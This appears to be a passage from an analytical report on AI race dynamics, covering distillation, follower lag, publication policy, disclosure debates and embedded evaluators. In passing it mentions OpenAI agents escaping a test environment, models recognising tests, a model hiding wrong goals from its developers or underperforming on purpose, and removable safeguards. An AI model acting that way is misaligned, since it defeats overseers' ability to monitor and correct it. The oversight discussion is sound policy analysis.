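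However, DeepSeek could have benefited from OpenAI's models without copying them on purpose. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train R1's underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. That model was already better than GPT-4o at reasoning problems, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, and reinforcement learning works only if a model sometimes gets the answer right. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, credited open research instead, saying DeepSeek had added new ideas to other people's published work (Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*).

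The evidence of deliberate distillation is stronger for later models. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This shows how much the companies wanted the answers but doesn't measure what they gained from them. Interconnects argues that distillation contributed little, if anything, to Moonshot's Kimi K3, because copying can't explain how good the model is.

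A leader can limit distillation by blocking accounts or hiding its models' reasoning, but these precautions work only while competitors take them too. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that OpenAI had hidden its models' reasoning to keep it from rivals but had less to protect once R1 showed its own reasoning.

Finally, competitors can gain know-how by hiring a rival's employees or by theft. In 2025 Meta hired several researchers who had worked on o1. American prosecutors charged a Google engineer in 2024 with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 43 role-playing exercises about an AI race and found that theft of models or algorithms was among the most common events.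 Players risk nothing by stealing, so this is weak evidence about real governments.

No public evidence suggests that theft helped DeepSeek build R1, and hiring from American companies probably didn't help much. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked outside China.

### How far behind are the followers?

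Researchers usually measure a follower's lag by how long ago the leading models reached its current score. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) have both done this for models with openly available weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several more estimates.

| Measured by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall capability of open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
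| Epoch AI | Hacking skills of open models, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open models' understanding of furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| AISI | Open models on narrow hacking tasks, 2026 | 4–5 months |
| CAISI | Overall capability of DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |

The measured lag depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months behind on CAISI's tests but five on AISI's. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so public tests probably make followers look closer than they are. Models can also be months apart with nearly equal scores, so a lag of months is compatible with the difference of about 3% that China Daily's *China narrowing AI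 gap with US* (2026) reports between the performance of the best American and Chinese models.

*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) said in late November that Chinese models could be up to nine months behind American ones, and named export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes. If only the crackdown had changed, a growing lag would show how much Chinese developers had been learning from American models' answers. But they are also short of chips, so the effects of the two causes are hard to separate.

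Followers are keeping up while spending much less than the leaders. Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing power in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). More efficient research may explain some of the difference, but the followers probably also learn a lot from the leaders.

If followers learn from the leader, a leader that speeds up may speed them up too. Suppose followers learn everything from the leader and close a sixth of the gap each month. If the leader advances by one unit a month, the gap settles at six units, because followers then gain one unit a month too. If the leader advances by two units a month, the gap settles at 12 units and followers move twice as fast, but they are still six months behind. If secrecy halved the share of the gap that followers close each month, their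 lag would double to a year.

Bostrom described a more extreme possibility for military technology, in which secrets leak faster as the gap between countries widens, so no country can stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead. Faster research would then give both sides more destructive weapons sooner without increasing the lead. He suggested that a leader might do better to advance as slowly as it could while keeping an acceptable lead.

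Arbel and Tokson point out that some technological leads, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. AI methods are easier to pass on, although the data centres needed to use them are not.

### Evidence from patents

The best measurements of how publication affects competitors come from patents, because a change in American law altered when inventions were disclosed across the whole economy at once. The United States used to keep a patent application secret until it granted the patent, often three years or more after filing. Since November 2000, it has published most applications 18 months after filing.

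In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023) studied an American law that brought the disclosure of patents forward by about two years. They compared American patents before and after the law with European patents on the same inventions, whose publication rules had not changed. Under the new law, later inventors cited the American patents sooner and more often, so the knowledge was spreading faster.

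Duplication seems to have fallen. Patents that had been nearly identical became less alike, while related but more distant ones became more similar. Applicants also abandoned fewer applications, presumably because fewer had worked on something another inventor had already claimed. Companies whose delays had been one standard deviation longer raised their research spending by 4% after the change.

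These effects have mixed implications for an AI race. Earlier publication reduced wasted effort, but it also spread methods faster and increased spending, so it probably intensified competition in two of the four senses of the word.

The results may not carry over directly to AI. Patent owners can tolerate publication because they have a legal right to stop imitators. AI developers protect most training methods as trade secrets, and lose that protection if they publish. The 18-month delay before a patent application is published is also very long in AI. If OpenAI had applied for a patent on o1's method on the day it announced the model, the application would have become public in March 2026, 14 months after R1.

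### Developers publish less

AI companies once published most of their research. Google described the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In February 2023 Google told its researchers to hold back papers until it had turned the work into products, according to the Washington Post. The next month OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training data and training method from its technical report on the model, citing competition and safety.

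Safety was a more prominent reason at Anthropic, which announced that year that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up the field. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also suggested that the industry's habit of publishing openly might have to end. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues quote both companies in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* and make a fuller case for restraint. They argue that a developer can still publish after waiting too long but can't withdraw what it has published. Open publication also helps the least careful developers, who are the most likely to use a dangerous method hastily, as much as it helps the others. They recommend that a board including safety and security staff review risky papers before publication, and that developers store withheld findings in private, time-stamped archives so researchers can still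 prove they were first.

When companies keep their methods secret, outside researchers can't find flaws in them, and the companies find it harder to attract investors and talented staff than those that publish.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had further tightened its publication rules. Researchers had to wait six months before publishing "strategic" papers on generative AI, and often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published at all. Some researchers said the company had also blocked a paper that made its Gemini models look worse than GPT-4. Six months is about as long as many of the measured lags, so the delay could protect much of a lead if competitors had no other way to learn the method. Blocking an unflattering comparison protects the company's reputation instead, and leaves rivals and the public with a less accurate picture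 of its models.

In November 2026, Anthropic redacted evidence about how AI was speeding up its research, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers.

### Does publication help attackers more than defenders?

Few malicious users could build a frontier model even with the complete recipe. They benefit more from a released model, particularly one they can download and change. Guo and colleagues warn that anyone can weaken R1's safeguards by training it further. Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months for hacking skills is therefore a rough estimate of how long attackers must wait for a model they can run without anyone watching.

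Some research findings can be used to cause harm without access to a frontier model. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) proposed a test for whether publishing such a finding would reduce harm. The answer depends on whether attackers would have discovered the finding anyway and whether they can understand and use it. For defenders, it also depends on whether a good countermeasure exists, how many people are looking for one, and how quickly everyone can adopt it.

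Computer security experts usually favour publishing flaws once the software's maker has had time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers can't assume the same rule works for them. Nobody can protect the public from convincing fake messages by sending out a fix, as a software company can do for millions of computers.

AI may now be weakening the rule in computer security too. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the openly available model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Turning a fix into an attack used to require scarce skill, which gave defenders some time. If a cheap model can do it, publishing a fix before distributing it may help attackers more.

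The test leads to a different answer for the results on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published on November 30, 2026. Lattice cryptography protects information with mathematical problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. An internal Claude model found the results, which filled four papers. One describes a new quantum attack on some of these problems, and the other three support the security of certain lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, concluded that the attack does not break the main American standards, but expected the attack to improve.

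Attackers can't do much with this attack yet because it needs a large quantum computer, which nobody is known to have. Other developers' models are only months behind, so someone else would probably have found the attack before such a computer existed. Defenders can use it immediately to choose safer systems, and early warning is more valuable because replacing encryption takes years. The three reassuring papers also help defenders avoid replacing systems that are still sound. The main drawback is an attention hazard, because the attack shows other researchers where to look for a better one. On balance, publication is the better choice under Shevlane and Dafoe's test.

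It favours more secrecy for a second set of discoveries, about cryptography already in use. That same week, American officials urged organisations to switch to newer systems faster because of these discoveries, but nobody published the methods, The Record reported. If attackers could use the methods before defenders had switched, the details would help attackers more than defenders. Attackers could still infer from the warning that there was something to find, much as Flyorov had from the physicists' silence. But without the warning, most defenders would have had no reason to hurry.

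## Does informing the public and governments slow the race?

Legislators, journalists, investors and voters also learn from what AI developers publish, and some of them can press developers to be careful in ways competitors can't. AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo have argued that this benefit outweighs whatever rivals gain. Others fear that governments will join the race once they learn how powerful AI is.

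### Christiano's case for sharing test results

In 2023 Christiano ran the research centre whose evaluation team later became METR. The team had tested GPT-4 and Claude as agents that carry out tasks over many steps, but it published its findings without transcripts or details of how it had built the agents. Christiano thought it should eventually publish much more, including tests, scores, descriptions of what agents did well and badly, and even small improvements in agent design that were hard to separate from the results.

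Christiano's premise was that people who underestimate AI make dangerous mistakes. A developer that thinks its model is harmless won't pay to protect it from thieves, and may wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. He also expected governments to act mainly in response to dangerous capabilities. He guessed that a realistic improvement in people's understanding of AI capabilities could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent.

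His second premise was that sharing would speed up AI only a little, because the most eager developers were already working about as fast as money, chips and trained staff allowed, and they knew their models' strengths from daily use. Published results would mostly teach people outside the field.

Christiano also thought some of the speed-up would slow later progress. If companies spent billions on larger models but only millions on turning them into agents, cheap improvements would accumulate until someone made them all at once. Making them early would leave fewer for later. He guessed that gaining a day now through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, though he found anything from zero to 0.9 days plausible.

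On that guess, powerful AI would still arrive half a day sooner. Christiano accepted this because he thought time would be more valuable later, when researchers would have more capable systems to study. If a later day is worth two days now, losing one day now and getting half a day back later breaks even. He thought a later day might be worth much more, especially to governments. If only 0.2 days came back, a later day would have to be worth five days now to break even.

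This reasoning works only for neglected parts of AI development. If every part moved forward by a day, powerful AI would arrive a day sooner, as Christiano acknowledged. He thought better or more plentiful chips would speed up later progress too.

He also argued that agents are safer than a single larger model with the same abilities, because they work in steps that people can read. Even without this argument, he put the benefits of sharing at five to ten times the downsides, which he called a wild guess.

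### Objections, and how the premises have aged

Critics doubted that agents' reasoning would stay readable. One predicted that companies would improve agents by training them end to end on complicated tasks, which would make their reasoning harder to follow. He still favoured sharing test results.

Others questioned whether speeding up progress now would slow it later. They argued that people who practise building agents now will get better at it, and that extra time later is no help if the next jump in capability causes the disaster. Another critic feared that developers would compete for the highest score on a test of dangerous abilities, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. The evaluation team replied that it had reported only how many agents completed each task, which made models harder to compare.

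The most pessimistic critic said that knowing about dangerous capabilities would not help, because nobody had a workable plan for responding once they appeared. He wanted hard limits on capabilities immediately. Most specialists seem to have been less pessimistic. A large funder of AI safety research asked 47 senior people in the field whether it should pay for better measurements of language models, and 25 of the 30 who answered were positive. The 17 who did not answer may have been less keen.

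Three years later, the premise about readable agents looks weakest. OpenAI and DeepSeek built their reasoning models by rewarding results, much as the critic had predicted, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment. The premise that agents are neglected no longer holds, since they are now a main product of the leading companies. Speeding up work on them today would probably slow later progress much less than it would have then.

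The other two premises have held up better. Announcements of new capabilities seem to have moved competitors' launches by weeks, if at all, which fits Christiano's view that developers were already close to full speed. His worry about models that recognise tests was also justified. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now expects models to become more aware that they are being tested (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

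### Kokotajlo's case against secret AGI

Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, once thought that openness would start an intense race, which someone would win by cutting corners on safety. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which the project published in April 2025, he explained why he had changed his mind. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best people at every mental task, and he thought there was a good chance that a company would build one before 2030.

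He expected the company to keep its AGI secret at first. He estimated that new capabilities typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of them. Executives with an AGI would want to wait longer, because they would fear that the public would be angry, rivals would speed up and the government would order them to stop. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding.

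Only a few dozen people would then check whether the system was trustworthy, and equally few executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought this group would probably approve a dangerous system by mistake. Some failures are easy to find and fix, but a capable system with the wrong goals might hide them from its developers. Even if the system were safe, the people who controlled it would have unprecedented power, and he thought they would be tempted to abuse it.

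Kokotajlo also came to believe that secrecy would not slow the race. He thought rivals would go almost as fast as they could anyway, and that Chinese spies would learn what was kept from American voters, as Soviet spies had with the atomic bomb. He has since said that security staff at leading AI companies tell him they assume China has already infiltrated the companies.

His proposals fall between secrecy and publishing a model's weights:

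- Once a company's systems reach certain scores, it publishes its best internal results on every important capability.
- It gives at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally.
- It publishes its reasons for thinking its work is safe, accepts public comments, and lets employees criticise those reasons without asking permission.

Kokotajlo estimated that these measures would put ten to a thousand times more brainpower into checking the company's reasoning and studying its models. He accepted that some malicious users would learn things sooner.

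### The reply: how much would leak?

One critic pointed out that American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. A company that followed Kokotajlo's rules could therefore reveal a lot to its American competitors. Its scores would show them which research directions worked and help them raise money, and they could train their own models on answers obtained through the outside researchers. The critic also worried that careful companies would share more than reckless ones, so that information would flow mainly from the careful companies to the reckless ones.

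A defender of the proposals answered that a rule should apply to every company, so none would have to share alone. In his view, people in the industry and their investors already know roughly what is happening, while everyone else hears rumours that are easy to dismiss as hype without a credible source. He thought the main question was whether American companies would spend less on safety if their American rivals were closer behind. In the race models, a leader with a smaller margin usually does spend less, so his answer depends on outside pressure to offset that reduction.

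Both sides agree that disclosure would have some of each effect, but they disagree about how large each would be. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 20%, outside pressure would cut it to 18%, and every month of preparation lost to a faster race adds half a percentage point. Disclosure then reduces the risk if it speeds up the field by less than four months. If outside pressure cut the risk only to 19.8%, a speed-up of 12 days would cancel the benefit.

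Nobody has measured either quantity, but the proposals differ in how much they would reveal to rivals. Test scores alone seem to speed up rivals very little. Giving 10,000 researchers access is riskier, because Chinese companies reportedly used many fake accounts to collect Claude's answers. However, a company could monitor known researchers more easily than anonymous customers. Employees who speak freely about their work might reveal the most, because they know which methods succeeded.

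Events in 2026 also weaken Kokotajlo's claim that rivals will race as hard as they can regardless. OpenAI paused training and Anthropic delayed it, so both could have gone faster, and news that a competitor is ahead might persuade either to do so. But news of danger had the opposite effect on at least one rival. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, he cited the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, which he might never have learned about if OpenAI had not disclosed it.

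The benefit of outside pressure is just as uncertain. Kokotajlo's critic estimated a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would make companies spend less on safety, because they might spend the money on publicity and legal disputes instead. Pressure also helps only if someone can act on it, and publishing a safety report does not give readers the power to stop anything.

### Amodei's case for going beyond transparency

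Anthropic supported disclosure laws in 2025 because it didn't yet know enough to propose stricter ones. Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that the company had expected serious risks since at least 2023 but could not tell what form they would take or how to test for them. A detailed law might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the worst dangers. Transparency would produce evidence that legislators could later use to write narrow rules.

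Amodei now thinks the evidence has arrived, especially from Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking skills, and that transparency is no longer enough. He compares frontier models to airliners, which a regulator can ground. Under his proposal, independent testers would have to examine the largest models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release.

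His account supports Christiano's first premise, since he says policymakers have become more willing to act after seeing what models can do. But he also thinks their first steps are at least a year behind the technology, so disclosure may reach governments too late to slow anyone down.

Amodei has a commercial interest in these rules, because a company that already tests its models thoroughly could meet them more easily than a less careful competitor. The June rules also focus on releases, so developers could keep racing to build stronger systems for their own use. His November proposals address that gap. As Mowshowitz outlines them, they include embedded evaluators and a speed limit meant to keep AI from completely taking over its own improvement.

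### Do informed governments join the race?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy, warned in early 2023 that people who hear only that AI will be extremely powerful may conclude that their own country or company should build it first. He preferred messages explaining why even the first to build it might lose control of it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, shows how someone can take both messages seriously and still want to race. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China and lock down its AI secrets, and that a comfortable lead would let it slow down at the critical moment to make its systems safe. He predicted that the American government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

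The government's reaction to Mythos matched both Christiano's hopes and Karnofsky's fears. Officials set up a voluntary review of new models and also wanted Mythos for themselves, though the government has not taken over the leading companies.

The same mixture appeared on September 29, 2026, when President Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump also backed building more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

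The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that within days Trump also rejected those calls, despite some progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. By then his government knew about Mythos and the July break-in. It chose light oversight at home, faster construction and no joint slowdown with its main rival, which is close to what Karnofsky feared.

But what officials learned about AI did not necessarily cause these choices. Trump already favoured speed more than a year before Mythos, so he did not need a frightening disclosure to persuade him. Since then his administration has moved somewhat towards oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that it was considering giving the September accord legal force. Alarm seems to have made the administration somewhat more cautious without stopping it from racing.

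### What outsiders learned from one number

Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, points out that Amodei's September call for pacing did not say how to measure the pace. OpenAI suggested an answer on November 22. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of the company's models, a figure that developers normally keep secret.

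During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The loss measures how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is zero for a perfect prediction. The average loss over all tokens is the log-perplexity.

OpenAI tested its models on its own unpublished computer code. The table shows some of the values from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each value into the typical probability of the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

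| Model or milestone | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Two days later, METR used these data to estimate OpenAI's pace. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

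Outsiders also learned that OpenAI had an internal model with a lower loss than any it sold, the kind of fact Kokotajlo wanted companies to reveal. They could see that pretraining had hardly advanced for years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that the loss of GPT-5.2 was close to that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, so most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training.

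The cause of the change in 2026 is less clear. AI may have begun to speed up OpenAI's research, but *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president described the model it finished around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company then had plenty of unused computing power for larger runs. If this explanation is right, the jump is a case of the sudden catch-up that Christiano feared, though in pretraining rather than in agents.

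The measurements may also exaggerate the break. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it had little unseen code to test on. Two broader indices of capability show no similar break. METR suggested on December 5 that this mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

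Pachocki acknowledged that the graph shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but said that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. The graph doesn't show how OpenAI lowered the loss, only that pretraining still produces gains, as Raschka (2026) concluded the same day in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A leading competitor would already know this from its own training runs, so the news was probably more useful to smaller developers and to investors deciding whether to fund them.

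Pachocki hopes the figure will help developers slow down together. He proposes that they agree not to go below a certain loss until they can better understand and monitor their systems. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue that such a limit would be good but weaker than other ways of pacing, partly because companies could build very capable models that score badly on the chosen text.

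Companies could also keep improving their models after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that open reasoning models with constant pretraining loss improved 52% as fast as the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the most advanced closed models behave similarly, a limit on pretraining loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

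Comparing companies is harder than following one company over time. If two models predict a line of code equally well, with a total loss of 8, the model that splits the line into 10 tokens has an average loss of 0.80 per token, while the one that splits it into 13 has an average of 0.62. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing their averages directly would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit.

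Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's analysis, said she hoped other companies would follow OpenAI's example. Anthropic and Google had not done so by the end of November, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Anthropic prefers capability tests. OpenAI has therefore shown its competitors how fast it is moving without learning the same about them.

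## Can disclosures be believed, and checked without leaking secrets?

OpenAI measured its pretraining loss on its own private code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement and have to take the company's word for the figures, as they do for most of what AI developers publish. The race models assume that everyone believes a public capability. In practice, a claim that rivals don't believe leaves their estimates of a developer's capabilities unchanged, and a misleading claim that they do believe makes those estimates less accurate.

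### Why developers' own claims can mislead

A developer has reasons to exaggerate its models' capabilities to some audiences and understate them to others. Exaggerating can attract investors, who pay for fast progress, while understating can help it avoid the costly safeguards that regulators may demand for a dangerous model. It may want rivals to think they can't catch up, or to think there is no hurry.

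Lying is legally risky, but a developer can mislead people by choosing which true results to publish. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high ranking for Llama 4 on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Meta had earned this ranking with a version tuned for conversation, which differed from the one people could download. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. Publishing only the best of many results inflates a score even if all the versions are equally good. If the scores of 27 identical models each have a typical random error of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average.

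Two honest measures of how much a company has sped up can also differ widely. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The figures measure different things, since an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run. But a company could truthfully give investors the higher figure and a regulator the lower one.

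### What does silence mean?

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a seller who can prove a product's quality may be unable to hide a bad product by staying silent. Suppose AI developers have capabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100, and investors can check any score a developer publishes. If everyone below 60 stayed silent, investors would assume that a silent developer scored 30, the group's average. A developer at 59 would then gain by publishing. Once the best of the silent developers had published, investors would lower their estimate of the rest, and the next best would publish too. This would continue until only the very worst had nothing to gain by publishing, so investors would take silence as a sign of low capability.

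Real readers are less suspicious than the theory assumes. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory with volunteers. Players with bad results often hid them, and the other players overestimated the hidden results.

The result also depends on disclosure not harming the developer, but in a race it can help competitors. Suppose the harm from publishing is equivalent to losing 20 points for a developer at 80 or below, and 60 points for one above 80, which has more worth copying. In equilibrium, only developers between about 66 and 80 publish. Nearly a quarter of the silent developers are above 80, and the average capability of the silent group is 46, hardly below the average for all developers, so investors learn very little from silence.

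A leader that wants its rivals to relax would rather look weak, but weakness is hard to prove. A developer can show that its model can do something. It can't easily show that it has no better model elsewhere, or that it didn't train the tested one to underperform. An honest laggard may therefore fail to reassure a frightened rival. If developers could prove weakness, Grossman and Milgrom's argument would apply in reverse. The weakest would prove it first, and rivals would conclude that a silent developer was strong.

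That suspicion is reasonable, because developers keep some strong models to themselves. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons for not releasing such a model, including the worry that releasing it would speed up others.

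### When a warning looks like a tactic

Developers also disclose signs of danger, but a rival may suspect that the aim is to slow it down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 theoretical paper, studies this problem with two competing labs. Each lab has a private system for detecting danger from future AI, and decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other lab.

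The model has two main results. In the first, which the paper calls a hysteresis trap, each lab sets too high a risk threshold for acting, because it could lose its place in the race if it acts. Even after a compelling warning, the labs then don't act together. In the second, a lab that selects evidence to make a warning look more severe can destroy trust in all the evidence the labs share.

A calculation separate from the paper shows how choosing which test results to disclose weakens a warning. Suppose there is a 10% chance that current systems are dangerous. A test raises an alarm 80% of the time if they are dangerous and 5% of the time if they are safe. A rival that sees an alarm from the only test should put the chance of danger at 64%. Now suppose the rival assumes that the lab ran ten independent tests and showed only an alarming one. Ten tests of a safe system produce at least one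 false alarm 40% of the time, so the rival should put the chance of danger at only 22%.

If the rival would start its own safety project once it thought the danger was 50% likely to be real, it would act on the honest warning and ignore the selected one. If it couldn't tell the two apart, it would ignore both. Showing all ten results would solve the problem, because about eight would indicate danger if the danger were real, and usually one or none would if it weren't.

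According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. This suggests that warnings should work best between companies with similar models and worst on a laggard that has nothing comparable to test, even though the laggard may be the developer that most needs a warning.

OpenAI's disclosure of the July 2026 break-in met this condition unusually well. OpenAI was admitting its own failure, so it had little reason to exaggerate. The victim could confirm the attack, METR investigated it, and Anthropic had reported incidents of its own. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the break-in had happened to it. A company that warned only about what rivals' future models might do would have no such support.

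### Why inspections can make a state less safe

Rivals that don't trust each other's word could allow inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom do this, even when an arms race leaves both sides poorer, because an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also show the other side how to attack. The usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, doesn't explain why they don't admit inspectors to remove that fear. An agreement must be transparent enough to deter cheating and secure enough for the state under inspection, and sometimes no level of inspection achieves both.

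In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other offers it a reward for not doing so. An agreement without inspections can last only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, G is how much better off the state is if it succeeds than if it is punished, k is the cost of trying, and δ is how much states value the next period compared with this one. On the left side, τ is the chance of catching an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, and S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war. That saving is the most the other state can offer as a reward.

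Suppose δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, G = 3.5 and k = 0.05, so the temptation is worth 0.27. If the saving is 0.5 and spies catch 30% of attempts, the left side of the condition is only 0.17 and the agreement fails. Inspectors who caught 80% would raise it to 0.37, which is enough. But if their findings also made an attack worth 0.2 more to the inspecting state, that state would have to keep 0.2 more of the saving to prefer the agreement. That would leave a reward of 0.3, lowering the left side to 0.22, and the agreement would fail again. This extends the condition to inspections in a simplified way, but it shows how better monitoring can leave too little reward to secure compliance.

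Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War although it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed how weak its forces were. The most successful agreement of that time limited only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside.

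AI developers face a similar trade-off, although they mainly risk losing their lead. To confirm that a company is pacing itself, an inspector would want to see its training runs, its experiments and the code behind them. A rival who saw the same material could copy the methods. Stolen model weights would be worse, because they would give the rival the finished system. Checking how many chips a company owns reveals much less, as with the warships.

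Unlike the states in Coe and Vaynman's cases, companies can admit an inspector who works for neither side, but the inspector then becomes a target. In 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public models, and later probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. To limit leaks, it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its researchers discuss unreleased models only by codename (METR, 2026). An evaluator that works inside several companies needs such precautions more than any one of them does, because a thief could take several companies' secrets from it at once.

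### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei calls embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see this material and publish their conclusions.

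In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the arrangements at the two companies. The details of METR's access come from 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). The other details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

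| Evaluator | Size or length | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic can't veto METR's risk analysis |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
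| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally | No results about internal-only models, and OpenAI may request redactions |

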